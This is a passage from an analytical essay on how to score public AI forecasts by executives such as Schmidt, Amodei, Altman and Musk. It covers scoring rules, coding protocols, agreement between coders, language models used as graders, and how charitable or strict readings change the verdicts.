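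A forecaster with the same central date but less certainty can lose less when the robot arrives late. Suppose she spreads her probability evenly over the 24 months from January 2027, so that F(t) is t/24, and the robot arrives after 18 months. The probability she gave to earlier dates adds 18³ / (3 × 24²), or 3.375 months, to her score, and the probability she gave to later dates adds 6³ / (3 × 24²), or 0.125. Her CRPS is 3.5 months, against 6 for the forecaster who was certain. If the robot had arrived on 31 December 2027, she would have scored 2 months and the other forecaster a perfect zero.

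The CRPS has no finite value if the event never happens, so a scorer needs to end the calculation at a fixed date, such as the end of 2035. She also has to choose the rungs of a ladder in advance. The main drawback of both scores is that she usually has to draw most of the curve herself, so the credit for a late arrival depends partly on the shape she chooses.

### Eric Schmidt's AI mathematicians

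The score for a 2025 forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, depends on how one treats a difference of a few weeks. According to a transcript of Moonshots (2025), a technology podcast, he thought it "likely" that we would see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". He said world-class AI programmers would follow "within the next one or two years". He reasoned that mathematics and programming have more limited languages than human speech, and that an AI can practise them endlessly using only electricity, since it doesn't need data from the real world.

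Moonshots released *Ex-Google CEO* (2025) in mid-July, but according to the episode notes, he recorded it on 5 June 2025. His one-year deadline was therefore 5 June 2026, though people who counted from the release would have waited until July. jessicata lists the claim under 2026, so a coder using that list could easily give him until 31 December.

In July 2025, soon after Schmidt spoke, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that is a competition for school pupils. The first result that clearly belongs in a discussion of world-class mathematicians came in May 2026, at most five weeks before Schmidt's deadline. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified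 the proof.

Many more results came after the deadline. In July the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample had come from work with Anthropic's model Fable. In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Those six months began almost exactly when Schmidt's year ended. The most problems resolved in any earlier year was four.

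| Verdict | What has to be true | When it became true | Brier score at 67.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | An AI has produced a result that would make a mathematician's name | May 2026 | 0.11 |
| Late | AI regularly solves major problems in many areas of mathematics | Second half of 2026 | 0.46 |
| Capability only | A model exists that could solve such problems, whether or not it has yet | By May 2026 | 0.11 |

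The 67.5% is the official midpoint for "likely". The capability-only verdict is the most lenient, because the forecast would have counted as true even if OpenAI had kept the proof to itself until August. On the actual dates, it matches the on-time verdict. A strict scorer could object to both verdicts on the grounds that one disproof might be a lucky success among many attempts, and that a mathematician also has to find questions worth asking. Requiring the AI to find such questions would make the forecast much harder to satisfy, perhaps even now.

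The on-time verdict seems the fairest. Schmidt said the mathematicians would "emerge", which describes a first appearance, and he discussed separately what would happen when they were "deployed at scale". People also call someone a world-class mathematician for one great theorem. But he was right by only a few weeks and on the basis of one result, so a scorer could reasonably prefer the late verdict.

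A ladder makes this choice less important. If the chance of success was the same every month, at a rate that gives 67.5% after a year, the probabilities are 43% by December 2025, 67.5% by June 2026, 81% by December 2026 and 89% by June 2027. Schmidt's RPS is 0.08 on the on-time verdict and 0.17 on the late one. It would have been 0.53 if no such AI had appeared by June 2027. The late verdict worsens his score but keeps it much closer to that of a forecaster who was right than to that of one who was wrong by years, and nobody has to decide how much credit a near miss deserves.

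A scorer who finds that Schmidt's one-year forecast about mathematicians came true late shouldn't extend its deadline with a correction he made to a different forecast. When the hosts mentioned a forecast of superintelligence around 2026 or 2027, Schmidt replied that such dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times". Applying that correction to the forecast about mathematicians would extend the year to between 18 and 24 months, and the forecast would succeed even on the stricter reading. But he was correcting what he called the San Francisco consensus on superintelligence, and he gave the year for mathematicians as his own opinion.

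In the same conversation, Schmidt also gave something close to a ladder of forecasts himself. He expected specialised "savants" in every field within five years, which he considered "pretty much in the bag", and digital superintelligence within ten. These are separate forecasts, due in June 2030 and June 2035, and the early success in mathematics doesn't count towards either. His forecast about programmers is due in June 2027 if we allow him the full two years.

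## Building a dataset of executives' predictions

Judging Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians required a transcript, a recording date and a decision about what "world-class" means. Comparing executives means making hundreds of such decisions in the same way for each speaker, which requires written rules and coders (people or models) to apply them.

### The Hamilton College study

In 2011 five final-year students at Hamilton College graded the predictions of 26 American columnists, politicians and television commentators. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air* (Donaldson, Doubleday et al.) covers September 2007 to December 2008, which included a presidential election and a financial crisis. The students listed the most widely read columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows, then drew names from the list at random. For a typical columnist, they read 20 randomly chosen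 columns.

To find predictions and rate their strength, the students compiled a dictionary of predictive words, each rated from 1 (no chance of happening) to 5 (will absolutely happen), with 3 for a hedge. When a coder found a new word, all five rated it and used the average. They removed "would" because speakers mostly used it for hypothetical cases.

Two students coded each person separately, then compared their lists and agreed on a final one. They dropped a prediction if its condition was not met. They dropped several by Bob Herbert of the *New York Times* because he had described what Clinton and Obama would each do if elected president.

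The published summary counts 472 predictions, although the totals for the 26 people add up to 436. Of those, 229 were right, 130 were wrong and 77 were hedged. Each person's score is

Score = 10 × (right − wrong) / all predictions

The economist Paul Krugman had 15 predictions right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, so he scored 10 × (15 − 1)/17, or 8.2, the best in the study. The columnist Cal Thomas had 1 right and 14 wrong, and scored −8.7.

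### What that score rewards

A hedged prediction earns no points but still counts in the total, so it pulls any score towards zero. The columnist Kathleen Parker had four predictions right, none wrong and two hedged, and scored 6.7. Without the hedges she would have scored a perfect 10. The television journalist Sam Donaldson had 7 right, 9 wrong and 9 hedged, and scored −0.8 instead of the −1.25 he would have had without the hedges. Under this rule, an executive who expects to be wrong more often than right would score higher by hedging everything.

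The students' significance test penalized hedges more heavily because it counted them as failures. George Will, another columnist, had 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged. The study lists him as significantly worse than a coin flip, though he was right more often than he was wrong. The test also used the chance of getting exactly 18 heads in 48 tosses, which is 2.6%. The usual test uses the chance of getting 18 or fewer, which is about 5.6% and therefore above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

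In the press release *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, Hamilton College said that anyone could match most of the 26 pundits by flipping a coin. If we leave out the hedged predictions, 64% of the rest were right, but that doesn't prove much skill because many were easy. For example, the students noted that David Brooks got credit for predicting that new financial oversight would follow the crisis.

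Like any simple count of hits and misses, the score also ignores confidence. Daniel (2011), in *Scoring the pundits*, objected that people can be right less than half the time and still make money if they bet heavily only when they are confident. He pointed out that the students had recorded how certain each prediction sounded and could have used this in the score. If a 5 in their dictionary meant 95% and a 4 meant 70%, for example, a miss would get a Brier score of 0.90 for a 5 and 0.49 for a 4.

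Conditional predictions did slightly worse than others. In a regression on the distance between a prediction's wording and the outcome, being conditional had a small but statistically significant coefficient of 0.108. The students had already removed predictions whose conditions failed, so the difference can't be explained by their suggestion that conditional predictions are "double-barreled", with a condition that has to come true before the prediction can. Conditional predictions may do worse because speakers think less carefully about situations they don't expect to arise.

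The biggest weakness is the small number of predictions per person, about 17 on average. By the students' test, 16 of the 26 people did neither better nor worse than a coin flip. The columnist Clarence Page made only six predictions, with two right, one wrong and three hedged, for a score of 1.7. Page would have scored 5.0 if a coder had marked the wrong prediction as right.

The students also replaced anyone who made fewer than five testable predictions. That was practical, but it excluded the vaguest speakers. In a dataset of executives, it would be better to keep them and report how many of their statements were untestable.

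### Which predictions to include

The yearly LessWrong lists by Jessica Taylor (jessicata) are much less formal. She calls them a convenience sample, meaning she doesn't search a fixed set of sources. She prefers specific claims about the near future because she can grade them sooner, and gives most of them a verdict of a few words, such as "Mostly false" or "Partially correct". She also grades herself, and marked one of her 2023 forecasts false because she had underestimated language models.

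Most of the predictions Taylor graded for 2025 overestimated AI. She warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a similar concern that collected predictions may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Taylor's lists are good evidence about particular claims, but not about how often executives are too optimistic.

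The bias is worse when someone collects predictions because they failed. Ballmer's remark about the iPhone is famous partly because it appeared in a list of dumb predictions. Suppose an executive makes 100 forecasts at 80% and 80 come true. She is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. A critic who lists only the 20 failures would calculate an average score of 0.64 and a success rate of zero.

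In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu began with a Reddit user's list of high-profile failed predictions by Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Luu looked at more of Zitron's predictions and found that they had also done badly, but nobody could have known that from the Reddit list.

The solution is to choose the sources before looking for predictions. A scorer might take every earnings call, published essay and interview longer than half an hour by ten executives in 2025, or a random sample of these sources. The annual State of AI Report makes this easy for its own forecasts, because each edition ends with about ten predictions and the next edition grades them all. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own forecasts, so its verdicts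 may be generous, but it can't leave out the failures.

Repetition can also distort a record. The Hamilton students noted that Senator Lindsey Graham hurt his score by repeatedly predicting, in different words, that John McCain would win the 2008 election. Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson benefited from repeating himself, since many of his predictions were identical in sentiment and most were right. The students had a field for repeated predictions and used it in their regressions, but they didn't discount repeats in the score.

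A coder should enter a repeated forecast once and attach the later interviews to that entry. Suppose an executive makes five different forecasts and four come true. If she states the failed one in 20 interviews and the coder counts it each time, her success rate falls from 80% to 17%. AI Impacts similarly removed repeat predictions made less than ten years apart. A restatement with a new date or more confidence still needs its own entry.

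Different predictions can also depend on the same event. Liberals did better than conservatives in the Hamilton study, which covered an election that Democrats won. The difference remained when the students removed predictions about the November election, but they were still reluctant to generalise from one period. A dataset of AI predictions has the same problem. Optimists would score badly on forecasts about mathematics due in 2025, but many of them would score well on those due in late 2026.

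### Hedges that disappear

NDTV turned Altman's "may" into "will", and Fortune did much the same to Amodei's "could". Independent graders make this mistake too. According to Luu, the Reddit list said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't score the claim, because a company that is losing money nearly always has to do one or the other.

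Even direct quotations can lose a hedge. jessicata quoted Amodei's code forecast as beginning "In 3 to 6 months", which leaves out "I think we'll be there". She also quoted a forecast about a new kind of language model without its probability, and the forecaster replied in the comments that the original had said about 75%. Another reader noticed that she had dated a forecast to 2035 when its ten years would start only after transformative AI arrived, and she replaced the entry. Publishing the list let other people catch these errors.

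### A coding protocol

The following steps would prevent most of these problems.

1. Choose the speakers, sources and dates, and write down the rule for what counts as a prediction.
2. Copy the exact words from a recording or transcript, along with the question and a few sentences on either side. Record the date the speaker said them and a link to the source.
3. Fill in separate fields for the event, scope, date, likelihood and condition. If the speaker left one out, leave it blank.
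4. Hide the speaker's name, and replace company names with "the company" where the sentence still makes sense.
5. Have at least two coders work alone. Each writes an operationalisation and an implied probability for every claim.
6. Measure how well the coders agree before they discuss anything. Then let them settle their differences, but keep the original answers.
7. Lock the readings with a date, so that nobody can change them after seeing the outcome.
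8. Give the operationalisations, without the probabilities, to other people who judge what happened.
9. Publish everything, including the void, open and untestable claims.

Hiding names won't disguise famous claims such as "90 percent of the code", which anyone who follows AI will recognise, but it is still worth doing for the hundreds of less famous ones. Separating interpretation from outcome checking, as in steps 7 and 8, matters more. In the Hamilton study, the people who interpreted the predictions also helped to check the outcomes, so a coder who knew that Obama had won could have read an ambiguous sentence more kindly or more harshly. Lehner and colleagues kept the two jobs apart when they tested inferred probabilities.

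### How well do the coders agree?

The Hamilton students had two coders for each person but published no measure of how often they agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical answers, but this can look high by accident. If two coders each mark 90% of claims "testable" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

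A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) shows how large the correction can be. Two students checked 198 outputs from a language model that had identified the sources, topics and methods in financial analysts' reports. One student passed 157 and the other 182. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 73.23%, which is 145 outputs. If those are the ones both students passed, the first student alone passed 12, the second alone passed 37, and neither passed the remaining 4.

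| | Lenient student passed it | Lenient student failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict student passed it** | 145 | 12 |
| **Strict student failed it** | 37 | 4 |

The students gave the same answer on 149 of the 198 outputs, or 75.3%. Chance agreement is 0.793 × 0.919 for passes plus 0.207 × 0.081 for failures, or 74.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.753 − 0.746)/(1 − 0.746), or about 0.03. Both students judged the model right on most outputs, but they hardly agreed on which outputs were wrong. They rejected four of the same outputs, and chance alone would have given about three.

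Kappa suits labels such as "conditional" and "unconditional", but not implied probabilities, because it treats 70% and 80% as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the size of the difference, and also works with more than two coders or with missing answers. Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between coders on the same claim and E is the average squared difference between all the answers, regardless of claim.

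Suppose one coder gives four claims 10%, 50%, 70% and 95%, and another gives them 30%, 50%, 80% and 95%. In percentage points, D is 125 and E is about 1,871, so alpha is 0.93. Kappa would be only 0.43, because the coders gave identical answers on just two claims. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8. If it is well below that, the written rules probably need revising, and the coders should try again on new claims.

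High agreement between coders doesn't show that their readings are correct, because both could have relied on the same headline that misreported what the executive said.

### Using language models as coders

Language models can read far more interviews than a group of students can, and they are fairly good at spotting predictions. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with labels from people, and found a kappa of 0.75 on whether a tweet contained a prediction. But its rules kept only the dominant prediction in each tweet. Applied to Musk's remark about superintelligence, that rule would keep either "may happen this year" or "next year for sure" and drop the other.

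Models can also judge outcomes well when the question is carefully written. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert forecaster checked 100 questions that an automated system had resolved and found four mistakes. The paper estimates the error rate at 4.9% (95% confidence interval: 1.6% to 9.8%). The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question. At these rates, a dataset of 500 predictions would take the expert about 108 hours, and the automated system would make about 25 mistakes.

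The error rate for executives' remarks is probably higher. The system in that study resolved questions that were written to be resolved, with a stated source for the answer, whereas executives in interviews seldom specify what would count. For example, AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that grades forecasts with AI assistance, treats as confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would have over $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. Its evidence is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in more than $270 billion from cloud computing, but much of that revenue comes from ordinary storage and software. The site acknowledges that the companies don't report AI revenue separately, so the claim should have stayed unresolved.

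Some projects compare grades from two models. Schnurr (2025) built a system that extracts and grades every prediction on *All-In*, a podcast about business and technology. GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1 agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades, and when they differed, Grok was more likely to grade the prediction wrong. Schnurr found that most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. If each model accordingly marked about half the predictions right, kappa would be about 0.78.

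Models agree less when they have more labels to choose from. In a 2026 study by Lenz, models labeled recent factual claims "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". Pairs of leading models picked the same label between 53% and 75% of the time. The 75% was for two versions of the same model, one with web search and one without. On about a third of the claims, the verdicts were at least two steps apart, such as "true" and "misleading". Labels such as "mostly false" are likely to be just as hard to apply consistently to a list of predictions.

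Two models may have learned the same mistake, so how often they agree doesn't show how often they are wrong. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to grade 2,218 claims from 474 posts by Marcus. The summary doesn't include how often the models' verdicts matched a person's. Anyone who writes 474 posts on one subject will repeat some claims, so the finding that Marcus was right more often than wrong could depend heavily on how the project counted repeats.

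Extracted predictions also need to be checked against their sources. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions and then read the posts it linked to. ChatGPT had misread some of them, usually in a way that would have made the prediction false. Models may also have information about what happened after a prediction, which makes it hard to use them to interpret the prediction without hindsight.

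For now, it is sensible to let models search the transcripts and draft each record, while people decide how to interpret each prediction. If models judge the outcomes, a person should check a random sample of about 100 and publish the error rate.

### A record for Mark Zuckerberg

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a forecast about the coding agents his company was building for its own use. The table shows the forecast's five parts, taken from its entry in jessicata's list.

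| Field | Zuckerberg's words | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "most of the code" is "written by AI", and "I don't mean autocomplete" | AI writes over 50% of merged lines, not counting autocomplete |
| Scope | code "going toward these efforts" | Meta's internal coding-agent projects |
| Date | "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" | By the end of the eighteenth month |
| Likelihood | "I would guess" | 67% by that date |
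| Condition | None | None |

The 67% comes from treating "12 to 18 months" as a loose range and leaving a third of the probability for after it. "I would guess" is a reason to use 67% instead of the usual 75%, but not to go below 67%. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.11 if it comes true and 0.45 if it doesn't.

A coder would need the original recording to complete the record. The list gives the year but not the day, so the deadline could be anywhere from July 2026 to June 2027. It also has an ellipsis just before "I would guess", where Zuckerberg may have explained what "these efforts" were. If he meant Meta's AI research as a whole, the scope is much wider than the table suggests.

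A headline might shorten this forecast to "AI will write most of Meta's code by 2026". That would omit that it was a guess, bring the deadline forward and extend the forecast to all of Meta's code, including Facebook's and Instagram's. Whoever judges the outcome should look for Meta's figure for the projects the forecast covered. If Meta announced that AI wrote 40% of all its code, the forecast could still be true, because a team that builds coding agents may well use them more than other teams do.

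## How much the choice of reading changes the verdict

At least seven well-known AI forecasts by executives have passed their deadlines. Six of them are Altman's forecast that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's two about code, Musk's two about AI smarter than people, and Schmidt's about mathematicians. Altman made the seventh in October 2025, when he said "we think it is plausible that by September of next year" OpenAI would have an automated research intern (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal, according to its own measurements.

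The first table shows what has to happen for each forecast to come true on each reading.

| Forecast | Charitable | Ordinary | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, agents, 2025 | Some companies use agents for real work | Agents change what many companies produce | Same as ordinary |
| Amodei, 90% of code, September 2025 | Anthropic's code, including scripts | All professional code, merged lines | Same as ordinary |
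| Amodei, essentially all code, March 2026 | Anthropic's code, including scripts | All professional code, merged lines | Same as ordinary |
| Musk, smarter than any one human, end of 2025 | Better than anyone at most intellectual tasks | Better than anyone at nearly all of them | Better than anyone at all of them |
| Musk, superintelligence, 2025 | Better than everyone at many hard problems | Better than everyone at nearly all intellectual tasks | Better than everyone at all of them |
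| Schmidt, AI mathematicians, June 2026 | One result that would make a mathematician's name | Same as charitable | Regular solutions to major problems in many areas |
| Altman, research intern, September 2026 | Well-defined tasks under human direction | Same as charitable | Independent work on tasks that take days |

Each reading also needs a probability. The ordinary reading of "may" is 50%, with a range from 10%, a speaker's best case, to 60%, the top of Wark's range. Using the same numbers for "plausible" is a guess. "Likely" and "probably" get 67.5%, the midpoint of the official range of 55% to 80%. Amodei's "I think we'll be there in three to six months" gets 75%, with a range of 60% to 95%.

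The charitable scorer picks the version of the event most likely to have come true, then the probability that gives the best score for that outcome. The strict scorer picks the version least likely to have come true, then the probability that gives the worst score. The last column shows which single change to the ordinary reading affects its score most.

| Forecast | Charitable | Ordinary | Strict | Biggest single change |
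|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, agents | True at 60%: 0.16 | False at 50%: 0.25 | False at 60%: 0.36 | Likelihood, to 0.01 |
| Amodei, 90% of code | True at 95%: 0.00 | False at 75%: 0.56 | False at 95%: 0.90 | Likelihood, to 0.90 |
| Amodei, essentially all code | False at 10%: 0.01 | False at 50%: 0.25 | False at 60%: 0.36 | Likelihood, to 0.01 |
| Musk, smarter than any one human | False at 55%: 0.30 | False at 67.5%: 0.46 | False at 80%: 0.64 | Likelihood, to 0.64 |
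| Musk, superintelligence | False at 10%: 0.01 | False at 50%: 0.25 | False at 60%: 0.36 | Likelihood, to 0.01 |
| Schmidt, mathematicians | True at 80%: 0.04 | True at 67.5%: 0.11 | False at 80%: 0.64 | Definition, to 0.46 |
| Altman, research intern | True at 60%: 0.16 | True at 50%: 0.25 | False at 60%: 0.36 | Likelihood, to 0.81 |
| **Average** | **0.10** | **0.30** | **0.52** | |

These numbers are only illustrative. Seven famous claims aren't a representative sample, another scorer would choose different ranges, and the scores in both the charitable and strict columns rely on hindsight.

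Four of the seven forecasts came true on the charitable readings, two on the ordinary readings and none on the strict ones. Depending on the reading, the same seven remarks can make these executives look like good forecasters or much worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would average 0.25. Amodei's 90% forecast accounts for almost a third of the gap between the charitable and strict averages.

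### Verdicts and scores

Four verdicts change between the charitable and strict readings, always because of the definition or the scope. The scores depend more on the probabilities than on the verdicts. The average score ranges from 0.13 to 0.52 if we vary only the probabilities and keep the ordinary verdicts, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 if we vary only the verdicts and keep the ordinary probabilities.

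A 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so deciding whether agents joined the workforce in 2025 doesn't change Altman's ordinary score.

A forecast can get a worse Brier score for coming true than for failing, depending on what probability the hedge is taken to mean. Altman's agent forecast scores 0.16 if it came true and "may" meant 60%, but 0.01, which is better, if it failed and "may" meant 10%. An admirer therefore has to choose between arguing that his prediction was right and arguing for the reading that gives him the better score. A critic of OpenAI could give the research intern forecast the worst score by agreeing that the intern arrived and insisting that "plausible" meant 10%.

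Amodei's 90 percent forecast succeeds only if the scorer limits it to Anthropic and also counts scripts. These two favourable choices would improve his ordinary score from 0.56 to 0.06.

The choice of date alone doesn't flip any of the seven verdicts. It would matter for Schmidt under the strict definition, since a coder who gave him until the end of 2026 could mark even the strict version of his forecast true.

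Much of the spread disappears if the scorer has to read a word the same way each time. Four of the forecasts used "may" or "plausible". On the ordinary verdicts, a scorer who picks a new probability for each one can get an average score from 0.05 to 0.47. With one probability for all four, the average must fall between 0.19 and 0.31. Speakers may mean different things by "may", but a scorer who thinks so should say so before the forecasts' deadlines.

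### The case for charity

Spoken forecasts are less precise than contracts. Amodei was answering a question about jobs in front of an audience, and nobody in that position specifies merged lines of code. Hedges also carry information, since Altman chose "likely" for some forecasts and "may" for others. If scorers treat "may" as "will", speakers gain nothing by expressing doubt.

After judging Amodei's forecast probably false, Greenblatt worried in his post for Redwood Research about adding to "an incentive to not make any specific predictions". He said he would go out of his way to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions. He was less concerned about Amodei making aggressive predictions than about him not admitting when they failed.

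He is right about the incentive, but lenient verdicts are a poor way to fix it because they help vague speakers most, which gives speakers a reason to stop defining their terms. Musk's definition of superintelligence is so demanding that a charitable scorer can do little for his 2025 forecast except lower the probability. Altman never said what it would mean for agents to join the workforce, so the same scorer can mark him correct.

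It is better to give separate credit for making a testable forecast and for being right. Greenblatt did roughly this in another Redwood Research post, where he thought Anthropic deserved some credit for its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, even though he expected it to fail. A dataset can do the same by showing how many of each executive's statements were specific enough to test.

### The case for strictness

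Tetlock said high-status pundits have mastered "appearing to go out on a limb without actually going out on a limb". If scorers always accept the vague part of a forecast as a defence, the speaker can attract attention with the dramatic part without risking a bad score.

The speaker may gain money as well as attention. Marcus argues that Musk's mistaken timelines always err in the direction that helps his companies' share prices, and that Musk has no reason to stop while the press repeats them unchallenged. Pointing out later that a headline left out "probably" doesn't return money to investors who bought shares because of it.

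Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a website that tracks AI forecasts, applies this argument to Altman's 2023 claim that AGI could be achieved by 2025. The site acknowledges that he said "could be", but still marks him wrong and notes that the claim shaped market expectations.

A strict reading can hold speakers responsible for other people's mistakes. In September 2025, the news article *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* judged the CEO's forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code "not even close". It also said he had thought AI could be writing "essentially all" code in three months, when he had said twelve. A scorer who graded the forecast as the article's readers understood it would be using the journalist's deadline instead of the CEO's.

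Tetlock thought a rational pundit who knows the world is full of surprises has to stay vague to keep the trust of like-minded followers, so he wasn't accusing pundits of bad faith. Asking for explicit probabilities, as he does, is fairer than scoring a vague speaker as if they had given a high one. If the complaint is that a remark moved markets, the evidence should come from investors and prices, not from whether AGI arrived.

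### Rules for choosing a reading

A scorer who wants to avoid both extremes might ask what a typical listener understood at the time. This works well for Schmidt, whose listeners would probably have accepted one great theorem as enough, but badly for Amodei's code forecast, which reached several audiences. People in the room also heard what he said about the work left for programmers. Readers of Business Insider, which Daring Fireball quotes, first learned that AI "could be writing all of the code" within a year, the more tentative of his two forecasts. The best listener to imagine is one who heard the whole answer, though such people are probably rare.

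Another rule is to accept **the speaker's clarifications before the deadline**, but a clarification can make the forecast easier to meet, as happened with OpenAI's AI research intern. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which summarizes an interview with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the intern as able to "independently tackle tasks requiring a few days of human effort". On 6 September OpenAI defined it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

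Both definitions came before the end of September, so the rule accepts both. But OpenAI published the second in the same paragraph where it announced success. The difference may matter, because the company also reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A scorer should therefore accept only clarifications made before the speaker could know the result. That rule favours the reading that includes "independently", but the word may have come from the interviewer or the summary rather than from Pachocki. Interns also work under direction, so the forecast still looks true on an ordinary reading. Some coverage made the achievement sound smaller. Cawley's headline called the intern's work "menial tasks", and Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's definition without the part about tasks that take days.

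Discounting later reinterpretations keeps speakers from choosing a convenient meaning after the fact, but it can also exclude a fair correction. When Amodei defended the code forecast to Patel almost a year later, he was right that it had never been about getting rid of engineers, but the qualifier "at least at some places" was new. A scorer can use a late explanation to decide where to look in the original, but shouldn't count it as evidence by itself.

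Inhumain doesn't treat optimists and sceptics with equal charity. It says it doesn't penalise "cautious underestimates" unless they were clearly wrong about the direction. Suppose an optimist gives ten milestones an 80% chance each, a sceptic gives each 20%, and five arrive. Both should have an average Brier score of 0.34, but if the scorer excuses the sceptic's five misses, the sceptic's average improves to 0.04. Inhumain concludes from its data that people who predict rapid timelines have consistently been wrong, and a rule like this makes that conclusion easier to reach.

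Equal charity doesn't work when two people forecast the same event, because each is scored on a different definition. Under the definition that suits Amodei, which includes scripts, he scores 0.12 at Greenblatt's 65%. Under the one that suits sceptics, which counts only merged lines, a sceptic who said 20% scores 0.04. Both scores are good, but they don't show who understood AI better. Opponents need one shared definition, and each should give a probability for it.

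The scorer could instead report every plausible reading. With three probabilities, two dates, two scopes and three definitions, one sentence has 36 readings, and few people will study them all. For a word like AGI, the results may not narrow the question. Huang thinks AGI has arrived, while Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points to research papers that dispute this and propose new ways to measure AGI. A table that listed AGI as both achieved and not achieved would be accurate but of little use for judging Huang's claim.

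These problems suggest combining the rules. The scorer takes the forecast to mean what someone who heard the full answer would have understood, revises that reading only for clarifications made before the result was knowable, and applies it to everyone who forecast the same event. The scorer also reports the charitable and strict scores beside the main one, so readers can see whether the choice of reading mattered.

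### What public trackers do

Several projects publish rules for grading predictions, and they disagree about both hedges and near misses.

| Tracker | Hedged or vague claims | Near misses and late arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Avoids them by writing its own checkable forecasts | Half credit for partial hits, in a separate figure |
| Inhumain | Leaves out "hedged probabilities without specific outcomes" | Wrong if late, with a note if progress was substantial |
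| Keenable | Includes some and marks them low confidence | No credit for arriving late |
| AI Prophecy Index | Right or wrong only if the public record is specific enough | No stated rule |

The State of AI Report says it never edits a forecast's wording after publication and gives a reason for every verdict. It admits that readers should be suspicious of its partial hits. Its 2025 forecasts produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they get half credit and 70% if they count in full.

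Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is the strictest of the four. It grades only the stated deadline and scope, and it lists 44 misses by 30 people, including Amodei's two code forecasts. Its summary omits the "may" from the forecast that AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months. It also lists a forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that it describes as explicitly probabilistic, but it grades only the early dates he considered plausible. That resembles marking Amodei's essay wrong because powerful AI didn't arrive "as early as 2026". Keenable discloses this, but since it lists only misses, its record can't show how often anyone was right.

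The AI Prophecy Index used total cloud revenue to confirm a forecast about AI revenue, which broke its own sensible rule about specific evidence. The *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) from Intelligibberish, a small site that grades AI predictions, drops a hedge by putting the heading "AI Agents Will Join the Workforce in 2025" above a quotation in which Altman says "may".

Different projects can label the same forecast differently. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) marks Amodei's 90 percent forecast "FAILED", with asterisks for what Anthropic said about its own code. Keenable counts it as a miss, without qualification. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* calls it false in the relevant sense. It might well be a partial hit under the State of AI Report's rules, which include "a threshold that was approached but not crossed" in that category. It is worth checking a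 tracker's scoring rules before quoting its success rate.

### A bet with agreed terms

Two people who bet on a forecast have to settle most of these questions in advance. In June 2022, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. Image models at the time tended to mix up the parts of a scene. If prompted for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

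Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give the best available model five prompts, including "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail" and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and it would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

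Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the prompts for the llama, the basketball and a cat in a top hat. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts. He accepted a doubtful image of a robot farmer because he thought the change had made that prompt harder.

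Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to grade the images. They accepted only the cat, since the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. That gave Alexander one out of five, where he had given himself three for the same pictures under the same written terms. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

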